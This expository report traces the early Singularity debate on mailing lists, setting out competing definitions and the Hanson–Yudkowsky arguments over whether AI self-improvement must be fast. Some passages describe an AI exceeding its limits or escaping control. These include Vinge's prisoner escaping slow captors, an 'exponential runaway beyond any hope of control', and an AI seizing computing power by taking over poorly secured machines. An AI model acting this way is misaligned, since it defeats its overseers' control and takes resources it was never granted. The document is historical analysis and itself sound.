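# Whether a Singularity needs a hard takeoff, and what lower bounds on the growth of intelligence show

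## Terms and people in the early debate

The Singularity is the transition in human affairs that many futurists expect from the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, began speaking about it in the 1980s, and in the 1990s it became a regular topic on a few internet mailing lists. Much of the discussion there was about a sudden version, in which a machine reaches human ability, improves itself, and becomes far more intelligent than people within days or hours. Others expected the same rise to take years or decades, which raises the question of whether a rise that took thirty years instead of thirty hours would still be a Singularity.

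Anyone who insists on the thirty-hour version has to defend a forecast about how fast such machines can improve themselves. The thirty-year version may require only reasons to think that intelligence will reach at least a certain point, or grow at least at a certain pace, and that this minimum would already transform the world.

### Good's machine and Vinge's essay

The argument for a hard takeoff is older than the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, and those machines could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first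 ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people would ever need to make. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

Good's argument depends more on skill at design than on raw speed. He expected computers to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but still thought the machine would have to do an enormous amount of work in parallel. His argument doesn't specify how long one round of design takes. Ten rounds would fit into two weeks if each took an afternoon, but would take fifty years if each took five years. The logic is the same in both cases, although the word "explosion" suggests the shorter time.

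Vinge called this idea the "Singularity". In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an essay presented at a symposium sponsored in part by a NASA research centre, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He credited the word to John von Neumann, who had spoken in the 1950s of "some essential singularity" in human history, but thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", so his definition requires superhuman intelligence but does not specify a speed.

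He saw four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arrive:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The link between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biology might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

All of these routes except the biological one depend largely on better hardware, which had improved remarkably steadily for decades. Vinge based his forecast mostly on that trend, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

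Vinge argued for speed by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because each trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such trials at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. Progress would speed up, and would include the creation of still more intelligent entities on an even shorter timescale. From the human point of view, the old rules would cease to apply, "perhaps in the blink of an eye", in "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He pointed to Greg Bear's story *Blood Music*, in which the major changes take hours.

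Readers tended to forget that Vinge qualified "the blink of an eye" with "perhaps". His steadier claim was that the event would probably come faster than any technical revolution so far, a much weaker condition that a transition lasting several years could meet. The essay made the sudden Singularity famous, but a large part of it describes a gradual path to it through what he called intelligence amplification. By this he meant people becoming more capable through computers, networks and better interfaces. He thought this was a much easier route to superhumanity than pure AI and was already under way, mostly without its developers noticing. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence.

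Vinge's essay also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind of human quality that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. To illustrate the weak sort, he asked readers to imagine being locked in at home by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner would have a year to think for about every half minute the captors experienced, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. The difference between the two sorts seemed profound to him, since a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time might never produce a single human insight. He based his own guesses about the world after the Singularity on strong superhumanity, and remarked that many other people's speculations seemed to assume only the weak sort.

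### The mailing lists and the people on them

The Extropians email list was the main meeting place. Extropians expected science and technology to bring very long lives, powerful computers and molecular-scale manufacturing, and they argued about all of it there. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* lists about 256,000 messages in the archive over twenty years.

Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings. *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson 1998) limited each comment to 1,500 words. Thirteen people sent comments, and Vinge replied to them. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and I. J. Good were also invited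 but did not send comments. Anyone could then join an open discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

Besides Vinge and Hanson, the names that matter most from that exchange are these:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, argued for a very fast transition. In an essay that grew out of the symposium, Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, he expected AI to stall for a time and then to make "a sharp snap upwards".
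- Max More, the philosopher who founded extropianism, had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he did doubt that superintelligence would follow at once. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised.
- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later wrote the book *Superintelligence*, took seriously the possibility that the earliest superhuman minds would be uploads. An upload is a human mind run as a computer simulation of a particular brain.

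Yudkowsky later created his own mailing list, SL4 (LessWrong, *history of less wrong*). Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000, five months before the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research organisation in which Yudkowsky was the central figure. SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", the fourth step on a scale of how much future technology a person can contemplate without alarm. *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* links that step to a single technology, superhuman intelligence. The list was deliberately narrower than its predecessor. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced topics.

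Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, also wrote an essay on what he called the hard takeoff hypothesis, and Michael Anissimov ran Accelerating Future, a website that collected essays on the subject. LessWrong's *AI takeoff* points readers to both. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed for years and debated at length on a shared blog in late 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson argued there that the AI revolution would be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many people inventing and improving many technologies over decades or centuries.

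### Hard and soft takeoff

"Takeoff" means the rise from roughly human-level intelligence to intelligence far beyond it. The terms "hard" and "soft" were already in use when Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to the Extropians list, sorted the possible futures into no Singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. LessWrong, a community website that grew partly out of the same circle, gives the timescales that later became usual: minutes, days or months for a hard takeoff, and years or decades for a soft one. A takeoff might be soft because the AI's learning methods need more computing power than the available hardware can supply, or the AI has to learn from events in the real world, which happen at their own pace.

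"Hard" and "soft" takeoff describe how quickly AI goes from human level to vastly superhuman. Fifty years of slow progress towards human-level AI, followed by one week in which it became vastly superhuman, would therefore be a hard takeoff. A soft takeoff is slow only by comparison, since even thirty years is a short time for a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

People at the time used these terms loosely. On the second day of the open discussion, Hanson, in a 1998 post headed *Singularity*, pressed Vinge on timing, which he took to be the central issue once Vinge had softened his claim that the future was unknowable. Eleven days later, Yudkowsky told the list that he could not think of a major technologist in the field who had heard of the "Strong Singularity" and preferred the "Soft" one. He meant by a Strong Singularity a very fast passage from slightly superhuman minds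 to vastly greater ones. Hanson, in another 1998 post headed *Singularity*, asked whether it was clear that all these people meant the same thing by the phrase, and why, if so many agreed, he could find no published analysis that had been through editorial review. The question was fair, because Yudkowsky had appealed to agreement among people who may each have understood the position differently.

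Later usage was still inconsistent. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, describes "singularity", "intelligence explosion" and "hard takeoff" as terms with overlapping and sometimes changing meanings. One source of confusion is that a takeoff can become extremely fast without any sudden jump. The AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted a "slow takeoff" of this kind and also thought an intelligence explosion very likely. Some philosophers include acceleration in the definition of a singularity. *Against the singularity hypothesis* defines a singularity hypothesis as the claim that the growth of some specified quantity will accelerate and that this acceleration will cause a break in human history. Under that definition, a steady rise would not qualify, however high it went. In this report, "hard" and "soft" refer only to how long the rise takes.

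### Lower bounds

A lower bound is a value that the true figure does not fall below. Suppose a gardener knows that every tomato plant of a certain variety grows taller than a metre and a half. That minimum is enough for her to rule out one-metre stakes, even though she doesn't know how tall her plants will grow.

If a neighbour's plant of the same variety once reached two metres, a gardener knows that a height of at least two metres is attainable, but not when her own plants will reach it, or whether they will. This is a lower bound on level. She has a lower bound on rate if she knows that her plants will grow at least two centimetres a day throughout June, which means they will gain at least sixty centimetres by the end of the month. With this she can work out a date by which they will have grown a given amount, but only within June, and only if whatever makes them grow that fast keeps working.

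A lower bound on the level of intelligence is a reason to think that at least a given level is attainable, but it doesn't specify when. Vinge came close to offering one in his 1998 post. He observed that uploading avoids most people's arguments that machine intelligence is impossible, because it copies a mind that already works. In its most conservative form, uploading would produce only weak superhumanity, as people ran the uploads on faster and faster computers, and the uploads "would not become much greater within themselves". To the outside world, though, a form of superhumanity would exist. Vinge did not call this a lower bound or use it to argue that a hard takeoff was unnecessary.

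A lower bound on rate is a reason to think that intelligence will grow at least at a given rate over a stated period. If someone could show that machines' ability, on some agreed measure, would at least double every year for ten years, it would grow at least 1,024-fold in that time. A lower bound never rules out much faster growth, and someone who relies on one can believe in a hard takeoff, disbelieve in it or have no opinion.

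No single text from the early debate appears to set out the whole argument from lower bounds. Its parts turn up in different places, and put together they run as follows:

1. Intelligence at least somewhat beyond the human level is attainable (a lower bound on level), or intelligence will grow at no less than some modest pace for a long enough time (a lower bound on rate).
2. That degree of intelligence, or that much growth, would be enough to bring about transformative change, meaning change on the scale of the farming or industrial revolution, whatever its speed.
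3. Transformative change that comes from greater-than-human intelligence is a Singularity, whether it takes thirty hours or thirty years.
4. A Singularity therefore does not need a hard takeoff.

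## Whether a Singularity is fast by definition

The third step of that argument concerns the meaning of "Singularity". Someone could accept that machines will pass human intelligence and transform the world over thirty years, but still say that this is too slow to be called a Singularity. They would be right under some of the definitions used on the mailing lists around 2000, but wrong under the definitions Vinge gave in 1998 and Yudkowsky gave in 2001.

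### Vinge's two claims

By mid-September 1998 Vinge had reduced his position to two claims. The first was that superhuman intelligence "appears to be a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years, and the second was that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The few years are the time before superhuman intelligence arrives. Neither claim includes an estimate of how long intelligence would take to go from human level to far beyond it.

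Some commentators take the word to mean more. Bostrom used the name "Verticality" for extremely steep progress, and Vinge replied that he saw this as "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. Vinge also said in three separate replies that he did not expect anything to become infinite, and he thought the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the name "Singularity". He had borrowed that name from general relativity as a metaphor for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated one. A forecasting model can fail in that way over several decades.

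Vinge's three scenarios were no Singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. They also suggest that a Singularity need not be fast, because he listed the soft takeoff separately from the future in which the Singularity "doesn't happen (or is not recognizable)". He did think a fast one was likelier. In a bet he called foolish, he ranked a "very hard takeoff" first, with the intelligence spread finely across a distributed computer system, and no Singularity second. Intelligence amplification tied for third with a scenario called Metaman, in which humanity and its machines grow together into something like a single global organism.

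Vinge expected Metaman to be "probably a very 'gentle' take off". When the idea came up at an AI conference in 1982, someone in the audience said he figured this version had happened centuries ago. Intelligence amplification was harder to classify. Vinge agreed that it might develop slowly, but thought it might turn explosive once it happened.

The future Vinge ranked second shows what he would have counted as being wrong. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why the Singularity never came by citing "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" (Moore's Law is the steady doubling of computing power every couple of years). Under this rule, the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same fixed amount, and a millionfold improvement adds only six such amounts. Vinge did not put the rule forward as true, and he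 admitted that he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software. In the failure he imagined, large systems keep collapsing under their own complexity and machines never reach human level. Machines that reached that level and then took forty years to pull far ahead would not have refuted him. He also wrote that a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one, which would make no sense if a Singularity required a hard takeoff.

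Speed could still matter to the second claim. If superhuman minds developed over thirty years, people might follow each stage and end up understanding the result, so superhuman intelligence would exist without progress having become any harder to understand. Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge had no decisive reply. He said that a more level-headed view of superhumans, similar to Hanson's, had come to seem more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years, and he defended as "very credible" only the mild claim that progress would be different in kind and less knowable than before. In his view, superhumans are hard to understand mainly because of the size of the gap between their minds and ours. Reaching the same level of intelligence more slowly would close that gap only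 if people became more intelligent too.

### Strong and Soft Singularities

Yudkowsky included speed in what he called the Strong Singularity. In *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), he predicted "a very fast trajectory" from roughly five times human intelligence to nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and billions of times human intelligence. He dismissed the slow alternative, a comprehensible future of material plenty, as impossible and "UnSingular", so by his usage the slow version isn't a Singularity.

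But "slow" was only one of the things he disliked about that future, and the word "Strong" covered more than speed. In the same post he listed five arguments against a Strong Singularity that he could not answer:

- Humanity destroys itself in a war fought with nuclear weapons or nanotechnology.
- Any superintelligence commits suicide.
- Any superintelligence leaves the universe.
- Game theory obliges superintelligences to treat people gently.
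- Unlimited computing power preserves every pattern, including human beings.

None of these describes a slow rise. The last two allow a very fast rise and change only what happens to people afterwards, so a Strong Singularity apparently had to end the human world as well as arrive quickly.

Yudkowsky's other writings from these years add further conditions. In his essay on the symposium, he considered self-improvement that eventually dies out, and counted it as a Singularity only if it did so at a level "unimaginably far above human intelligence". Anything lower was "an Inflexion Point, not a Singularity Point". This condition concerns the level of intelligence reached, so a process that took a century could meet it. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, a statement of what supporters of the Singularity had in common, Yudkowsky (2000) contrasted a Strong Singularity with "a more comprehensible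 one", which makes comprehensibility the criterion. Speed, level of intelligence and incomprehensibility are separate properties, so Hanson had good reason to ask whether everyone on the Strong side meant the same thing.

The choice of definition matters a great deal for biological intelligence enhancement, which Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, called a "Slow Horizon". Technology first has to improve people, who then improve the technology. He thought that surgical methods needed years of lead time and would have to begin in infancy to be truly effective, so each cycle would take about as long as a child takes to grow up. He granted that a few enhanced specialists might write the last lines of code for an AI, but wrote that "we will not actually be the Singularity".

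### The definition of 2001

Three years later, Yudkowsky gave a definition under which enhanced people could be the Singularity. Lee Corbin, a member of the Extropians list, had written that he understood Yudkowsky's institute to define the Singularity as infinite processing in a finite time. In *Re: Big Bang is Bunk*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied that the Singularity occurs as soon as any greater-than-human intelligence exists, "big or small". He considered the possibility of infinite processing an open problem in physics, not part of the definition. His only other condition was that the intelligence be "genuine, hardware transhumanity", which rules out ordinary humans "put together in interesting shapes".

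Defined this way, the Singularity is an event with a date but no speed. Brain surgery counts as a change of hardware, and Yudkowsky had already listed "neurohacking" among the technologies that qualify. If a child's altered brain grew up to be better than any natural one, that would therefore be the Singularity, even if the next improvement took another twenty years. Yudkowsky still expected the Singularity to be fast. In *Re: Singularity?*, a post from August 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that the whole thing would be over "before anyone has time to panic", adding "Or at least that's the idea." His 2001 definition would still hold if that forecast turned out to be wrong.

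The hardware condition excludes Metaman, or at least any version made only of ordinary people and better organisation. So the gentlest of Vinge's Singularities may not count as one for Yudkowsky, because of its hardware rather than its gentleness. Without a condition like this, a large company or the scientific community might already qualify, since each does things that no individual could. The man at the 1982 conference had noticed the same problem.

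Stirling Westrup (2001), in *Re: Big Bang is Bunk*, replied the next day by asking whose definition this was. He preferred to say that a singularity has occurred when a mind can improve its own intelligence enough to bootstrap itself into a "Power", Vinge's word in his fiction for a godlike intelligence. Self-improvement is the usual reason for expecting a hard takeoff, but Westrup pointed out that his definition "does not preclude any particular cycle time". By cycle time he meant the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one system to its improved successor.

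His examples make the point better than the definition does. A self-improving AI was only the first of five. He also listed:

- a group mind made of many people, which would redesign humanity by genetic modification
- cyborgs that design new parts for themselves and the surgery to fit them
- large numbers of uploaded or simulated brains working together on improving humanity
- tiny robots that rewire brains, with the rewired brains directing the next changes

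In the genetic case, he suggested using viruses to carry the changes, to shorten the cycle. He evidently expected the cycle to be long otherwise, and he still counted the result as a singularity. But he went too far in concluding that any self-sustaining feedback loop acting on human knowledge or intelligence would lead to one. Writing and printing are plausibly such loops, and they have been running for centuries.

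Goertzel (2001), in *FW: Singularity vs. Ronald Mcdonald*, also rejected the 2001 definition and offered two counterexamples. In the first, from a Stanisław Lem story, an AI called Honest Annie becomes superintelligent and at once stops communicating with people. A greater-than-human mind exists, but the human world goes on as before. In the second, people develop superb nanotechnology and can reshape the solar system, but discover that no mind can be significantly more intelligent than a human one. Goertzel thought this second case immensely unlikely, but not impossible.

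Yet he agreed with Yudkowsky that superhuman intelligence was the most likely path to a Singularity, and that it would very likely lead to one if it came. They expected nearly the same things but disagreed over whether "Singularity" names the cause or the effect. The argument from lower bounds avoids Goertzel's objection because it requires transformative change that comes from greater-than-human intelligence. Honest Annie doesn't meet this requirement because, despite its intelligence, it doesn't bring about transformative change. Nanotechnology alone doesn't meet it either, because the change wouldn't come from greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge doubted that nanotechnology alone would even be transformative, since he expected that without superintelligence the design problems would become so complex that progress would level off.

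### Definitions by rate of change

Other people on the list did define a Singularity by its speed. Harvey Newstrom (2001), in *What is the singularity?*, remembered an older and more general meaning, growth so steep that its curve becomes almost vertical and nobody can predict what lies beyond. Self-modifying AI was one of many possible causes, along with runaway nanotechnology, strange matter destroying the universe and "the advent of a true religion". Corbin (2001), in *RE: What is the singularity?*, quoted another member, Michael Butler, for whom a singularity is the point where the rate of change becomes "so great as to be incalculable". Corbin himself had always taken the capitalised word to mean "a few moments of truly global transformation on Earth".

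Under Corbin's definition, the third step of the lower-bound argument is false. He could agree with every forecast in the argument, including superhuman machines and a transformed world within thirty years, and still deny that a Singularity had occurred. He would then disagree with Vinge only about the word. Corbin seems to have recognized this, because he admitted that neither his usage nor Butler's corresponded very well with Vinge's, and added that "there may be no going back".

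Newstrom's version also has a mathematical problem. He wrote that any exponential curve soon becomes almost vertical, but exponential growth has no particular point where this happens. Something that doubles every year grows by the same proportion in the fiftieth year as in the first. If a graph of it ends in 2030, the line seems to shoot up just before 2030. If the graph is extended to 2040 and rescaled to fit, the same line looks flat in 2030 and seems to shoot up just before 2040. A definition based on speed alone therefore needs to specify a rate above which change counts as singular.

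In *Re: What is the singularity?*, E. Shaun Russell (2001), who worked for the Extropy Institute, came close to proposing a threshold for a Singularity. He suspected that human adaptability had so far risen in parallel with the pace of change, and was interested in the point where the two diverge. That threshold is usable, and a transition of thirty years might cross it, although nobody on the list seems to have measured either adaptability or the pace of change. Russell also complained that the word had become so "slippery and malleable" that he could no longer say he did not believe in the Singularity, and instead had to list the kinds he did not believe in, starting with the "Yudkowskian" one.

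Yudkowsky (2001) thought the vertical curve was a later confusion. *Re: What is the singularity?* reposts a letter he had written to a programming magazine the year before, with a short history of the term. In his account, Vinge first used it to mean the difficulty of understanding a future with beings more intelligent than the author. Others then tried to calculate a date, for instance by estimating when computers would match the processing power of the brain. Still others, including Yudkowsky, speculated "half-seriously" that once computers did the research, their speed would double in two years, then one year, then six months, and so on to infinity. People eventually merged these ideas and applied the word to any futuristic graph that went to infinity. One such graph showed world population becoming infinite in 2029, which had nothing to do with intelligence.

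The history is convincing about Vinge, but Newstrom's memory was more accurate than it suggests. Von Neumann's remark from the 1950s, which Vinge took to be about ordinary progress, shows that an older sense of the term, based on the pace of change, existed. In 1998 Vinge accepted that people could reasonably use the term in several ways, and said only that he himself used it for one particular form of progress.

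### Kurzweil's curves

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, was the best-known advocate of the Singularity as accelerating progress. In *The Singularity* (2001), he also gave intelligence a role, describing the Singularity as "a merger between human intelligence and machine intelligence". But he based his dates on long-run curves of technical progress, which he expected to continue through the arrival of superhuman machines.

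Yudkowsky (2002) found this baffling. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a post to SL4, he recalled that Kurzweil, in a public conversation with Vinge, had predicted superhuman AI for 2029 and then given 2040 as the earliest date at which the Singularity would start to "tear the fabric of human understanding". On another occasion, Yudkowsky had asked Kurzweil why AIs that think a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. Kurzweil replied that this was another reason to expect Moore's Law to stay on course. Yudkowsky concluded that what Kurzweil called the Singularity was only "the ordinary progress of technology".

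These recollections come from an opponent, in a post arguing that Kurzweil deserved less credit than others were giving him. If they are accurate, part of the disagreement is about what "Singularity" means. By the definition Yudkowsky had given a year earlier, Kurzweil was predicting a Singularity in 2029, eleven years before the date Kurzweil gave for what he called the Singularity. Yudkowsky partly conceded this when he wrote that his own circle used "Singularity" for one part of what Kurzweil predicted, the creation of transhuman minds.

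Yudkowsky and Kurzweil also had a real disagreement about whether superhuman minds would change the pace of progress or merely keep it going. In Yudkowsky's summary of Kurzweil's timeline, a thousand dollars buys the equivalent of one human brain, and a decade later it buys the equivalent of a thousand. That is about one doubling a year, with no jump when the machines surpass people. So Kurzweil, the person most closely associated with accelerating change, was describing a soft takeoff, a rise over decades. Yudkowsky objected that the machines in this timeline made no difference to the pace of progress.

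### Hanson's demand for a measure

Hanson couldn't tell what was supposed to be fast in the Strong Singularity. He had asked about "explosive growth", meaning a sudden and very rapid growth of the world economy. Yudkowsky answered that he did not "know or care" about that, and expected specific, concrete events, such as a superintelligence with a billion times a human's raw power. Hanson replied that the meaning of such multiples was unclear, because machines were already that much faster than people at arithmetic. He argued that intelligence matters for its ability to solve real problems, and that the natural measure of this ability is the income such thinkers can earn. He also wanted a date or a rate. Most people would accept that superintelligence might come within a billion years, so Yudkowsky had to be claiming more than that, and economic growth seemed to Hanson the natural way to say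 how much more. Anyone who rejected his measures would have to propose others.

Income is a flawed measure of intelligence because, if people could copy a brilliant machine cheaply, competition might drive down what each copy earned even while the copies together transformed the economy. The growth rate of the whole economy does not have this problem. Hanson's general point, that "very fast" means little until someone names the quantity and the rate, applies to every definition that includes speed. Definitions that depend only on greater-than-human intelligence don't need to specify a rate, but they still need a way to tell when a mind has passed the human level.

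### A slow takeoff with a singularity

The phrase "slow takeoff" caused the same confusion twenty years later. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that people usually work out how to build a slightly worse version of something before they can build the thing itself. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already transform the world, so radical change would come before the most powerful systems did. He called this a slow takeoff and proposed a test for it based on how quickly the world economy doubles. He still thought an intelligence explosion very likely, so a slow takeoff in his sense can lead to a Singularity.

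His position helps the lower-bound argument less than it seems to, because it shows only that a gradual approach is compatible with explosive growth later. It doesn't support the view that machines will keep improving at a steady pace and growth will never become explosive. Someone who holds that view has to rely on Vinge's definition or Yudkowsky's later one.

Christiano also argued that if takeoff is slow, AI will have bigger effects sooner. In a 2021 comment on the post, Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous. The word "slow" can mislead because it suggests a long wait, while Christiano was describing a world that starts changing earlier.

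The definitions compare as follows. Neither Hanson nor Christiano was defining the Singularity, so Hanson's entry is his test for explosive growth and Christiano's is the intelligence explosion he expected.

| Definition | Does it require speed? | What would count as its failure |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1998: superhuman intelligence, then less understandable progress | No | Superhuman intelligence never comes, or progress after it is as easy to understand as before |
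| Yudkowsky, 1998: Strong Singularity | Yes | The passage from slightly to vastly superhuman is slow, or stops early |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: any genuine greater-than-human intelligence | No | No such intelligence ever exists |
| Westrup, 2001: a mind that bootstraps itself into a Power | No | No mind can improve itself that far |
| Corbin, 2001: a few moments of global transformation | Yes | The transformation takes years |
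| Kurzweil, 2001: merger of human and machine intelligence | Accelerating progress, but over decades | The curves flatten before the merger |
| Hanson, 1998: explosive growth | Yes | The world economy never speeds up suddenly |
| Christiano, 2018: intelligence explosion | Not at the start | Self-improvement fades out before it goes far beyond human ability |

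## Whether self-improvement can proceed slowly

Even if a soft takeoff would count as a Singularity, it might be very unlikely. Yudkowsky thought so in 1998, arguing that an AI able to improve itself would either stall or improve very rapidly, and that steady improvement over decades would take a coincidence. Hanson disagreed, and the two debated it in long posts that September and again ten years later.

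### Snaps and bottlenecks

Hanson had asked what Yudkowsky based his forecast on, if not a comparison with earlier growth in intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that such comparisons don't help, because nothing in nature improves its own intelligence. Human brains, for example, did not redesign the evolution that shaped them. A "seed AI", his term for a program built to improve itself, would be both the designer and the thing it designs. He expected it to go through "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks", and to improve slowly only when people stepped in or added computing power.

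His reason was that each gain in intelligence makes the AI somewhat better at finding the next one. If each gain helps enough, one leads to another and intelligence rises sharply until the AI runs out of changes it knows how to make. Otherwise the gains shrink until the AI is stuck.

Later that month Hanson pressed Yudkowsky to put this into equations. The version Yudkowsky accepted describes an AI by its computing power (P), the speed and size of its code (O, for "optimization"), and its intelligence (I). In the first round of self-improvement, the AI gains C(P, O, I) in intelligence, where C is a function of all three. That makes it more intelligent, so its next gain is C(P, O, I + the first gain), and so on. Yudkowsky added up all these gains and called a small total a bottleneck and a large one a breakthrough.

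Suppose an AI starts at 100 on some scale and gains 10 in the first round. If each gain is half the size of the one before, the gains never total more than 20, and the AI gets stuck near 120. If each gain is one and a half times the one before, the AI passes 1,200 after ten rounds. Steady progress needs a ratio close to 1, and Yudkowsky saw no realistic way to get one. He wrote that an AI can't keep reusing the same optimization trick, just as someone can't compress all of Usenet to a single byte by running the compression program repeatedly. A small gain is therefore likely to be followed by no gain at all. A big gain frees enough computing power for a major redesign, which is likely to produce another big gain.

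Yudkowsky's sum leaves out how long each round takes. If each gain is 95% of the one before, the AI ends up at 300, and if a round takes a year, it needs about fourteen years to get halfway there. Yudkowsky would have said the self-improvement had petered out, but people living through those years would see steady progress. He also considered an AI that reworks its own code slowly, line by line, and called this "a large jump in slow motion", which would be a soft takeoff if it took thirty years.

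He answered that the speed would have to be just right. Computers and brains work at such different speeds that he would find it "a remarkable coincidence" if a jump looked steady on the human timescale instead of flat or vertical. But he allowed an exception if human programmers were unable to work on anything that happened on other timescales. This exception is large because people will build the first such systems, and they tend to work on things that show results within a few years. When a system stalls, they add hardware and try new ideas.

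### Many small insights

Hanson thought human history was a relevant guide and drew three lessons from it. People try the easiest big improvements first, which offsets their growing ability to make improvements. Growth is social, because the whole economy improves together. Big, easy improvements are rare, so most growth comes from many small ones. He saw no reason to expect a single AI to find a long series of easy improvements in its own design.

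Hanson thought AI research fit this pattern. If most of its progress came from half a dozen big insights, he argued, they would all fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at AI programming as the experts. Since this is far from true, he concluded that most of an expert's skill must be small insights gathered over years. He also pointed to Douglas Lenat, whose program EURISKO could improve its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky counted EURISKO among the field's few big wins, but Lenat himself had concluded from it that researchers had already found most of the big wins. He went on to build CYC, a huge collection of small pieces of knowledge.

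Yudkowsky replied that Lenat was wrong, since Cyc had failed at all its major goals. But Cyc's failure shows only that one way of collecting small pieces of knowledge did not work. Yudkowsky also tried Hanson's test, summing up general relativity in two sentences and five advances in AI in one line each. He said that understanding the two sentences on relativity takes years, but insisted that the theory was still one very complex big insight. But if an insight takes years of background to understand, Hanson's point mostly stands, because an AI would need that background too, though it might acquire it much faster than a student does.

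Yudkowsky also cited the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. Hanson answered that such breakthroughs changed how fast things could grow but did not cause sudden jumps in quantity. The number of Cro-Magnons did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. He accepted that history suggests further increases in growth rates, but thought this was far from support for "AI gods in a few weeks". Yudkowsky's reply was better than his reply about Lenat. He argued that evolution had made people more intelligent, and their numbers and culture then grew, but their intelligence did not speed up evolution. Because that feedback loop was missing, the lack of an explosion is little evidence of what would happen with one.

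*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a 2008 debate in which Hanson gave an example of a self-improvement loop. Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computer tools to make better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that tried it. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools do not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count because better tools did not give his engineers better brains. I think the case is stronger evidence against the idea that a small group with a head start will pull away from everyone else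 than against fast self-improvement itself.

### The keyhole

Yudkowsky returned to the coincidence argument in a 2008 blog post called *Hard Takeoff*. He compared self-improvement to a bond whose owner reinvests the interest, so that the yearly income compounds instead of staying fixed. Technology had grown exponentially while human brains stayed roughly constant, so he expected much steeper growth once technology could improve whatever was doing the research. In his view, such a process should either stall quickly or explode. He wrote that a critic who expects a gentle rise has to assume that the law of diminishing returns "will be exactly right", and he called the narrow range between the two outcomes a keyhole.

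He also listed events that could disrupt a smooth rise. An AI might suddenly gain much more computing power by renting it or by taking over poorly secured machines. He guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make it improve itself only ten times faster, which he still considered a large speed-up. The AI might also come to understand the theory of AI as well as human researchers do, which is when he expected the real explosion.

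His idea of petering out was broad enough to include an AI that would need another fifty years to make the changes it already had in mind. He counted such an AI as having effectively flatlined, but fifty years is within the usual range for a soft takeoff. The keyhole looks so small partly because he counted some slow takeoffs as flat.

The post concluded that no mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff in numbers, because there would be too many jumps and bottlenecks. One reader objected that Yudkowsky then could not say that it might take an hour or a day but not six months, and suggested that a lower bound on the growth curve might be enough to settle the matter. Yudkowsky answered that predicting the exact path of an asteroid is a different problem from estimating the size of the keyhole it must pass through to hit the Earth.

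That is a fair answer in principle. Someone who throws a dart blindfolded can be confident of missing a particular pinhead without knowing where the dart will land, but only if it could land almost anywhere. The reader pointed out that an AI starts out tied to human timescales, because people improve it, possibly for many years, and it then depends for a time on the human economy for parts.

The next day Yudkowsky accepted some of this. He described an AI that can't improve itself much but gets steadily better as researchers work on it, perhaps all the way to the level of an average human. He thought this unlikely but saw nothing that ruled it out, and he said it would count against him to some degree if it happened. But he did not think researchers could push an AI smoothly past the most intelligent humans without setting off an intelligence explosion.

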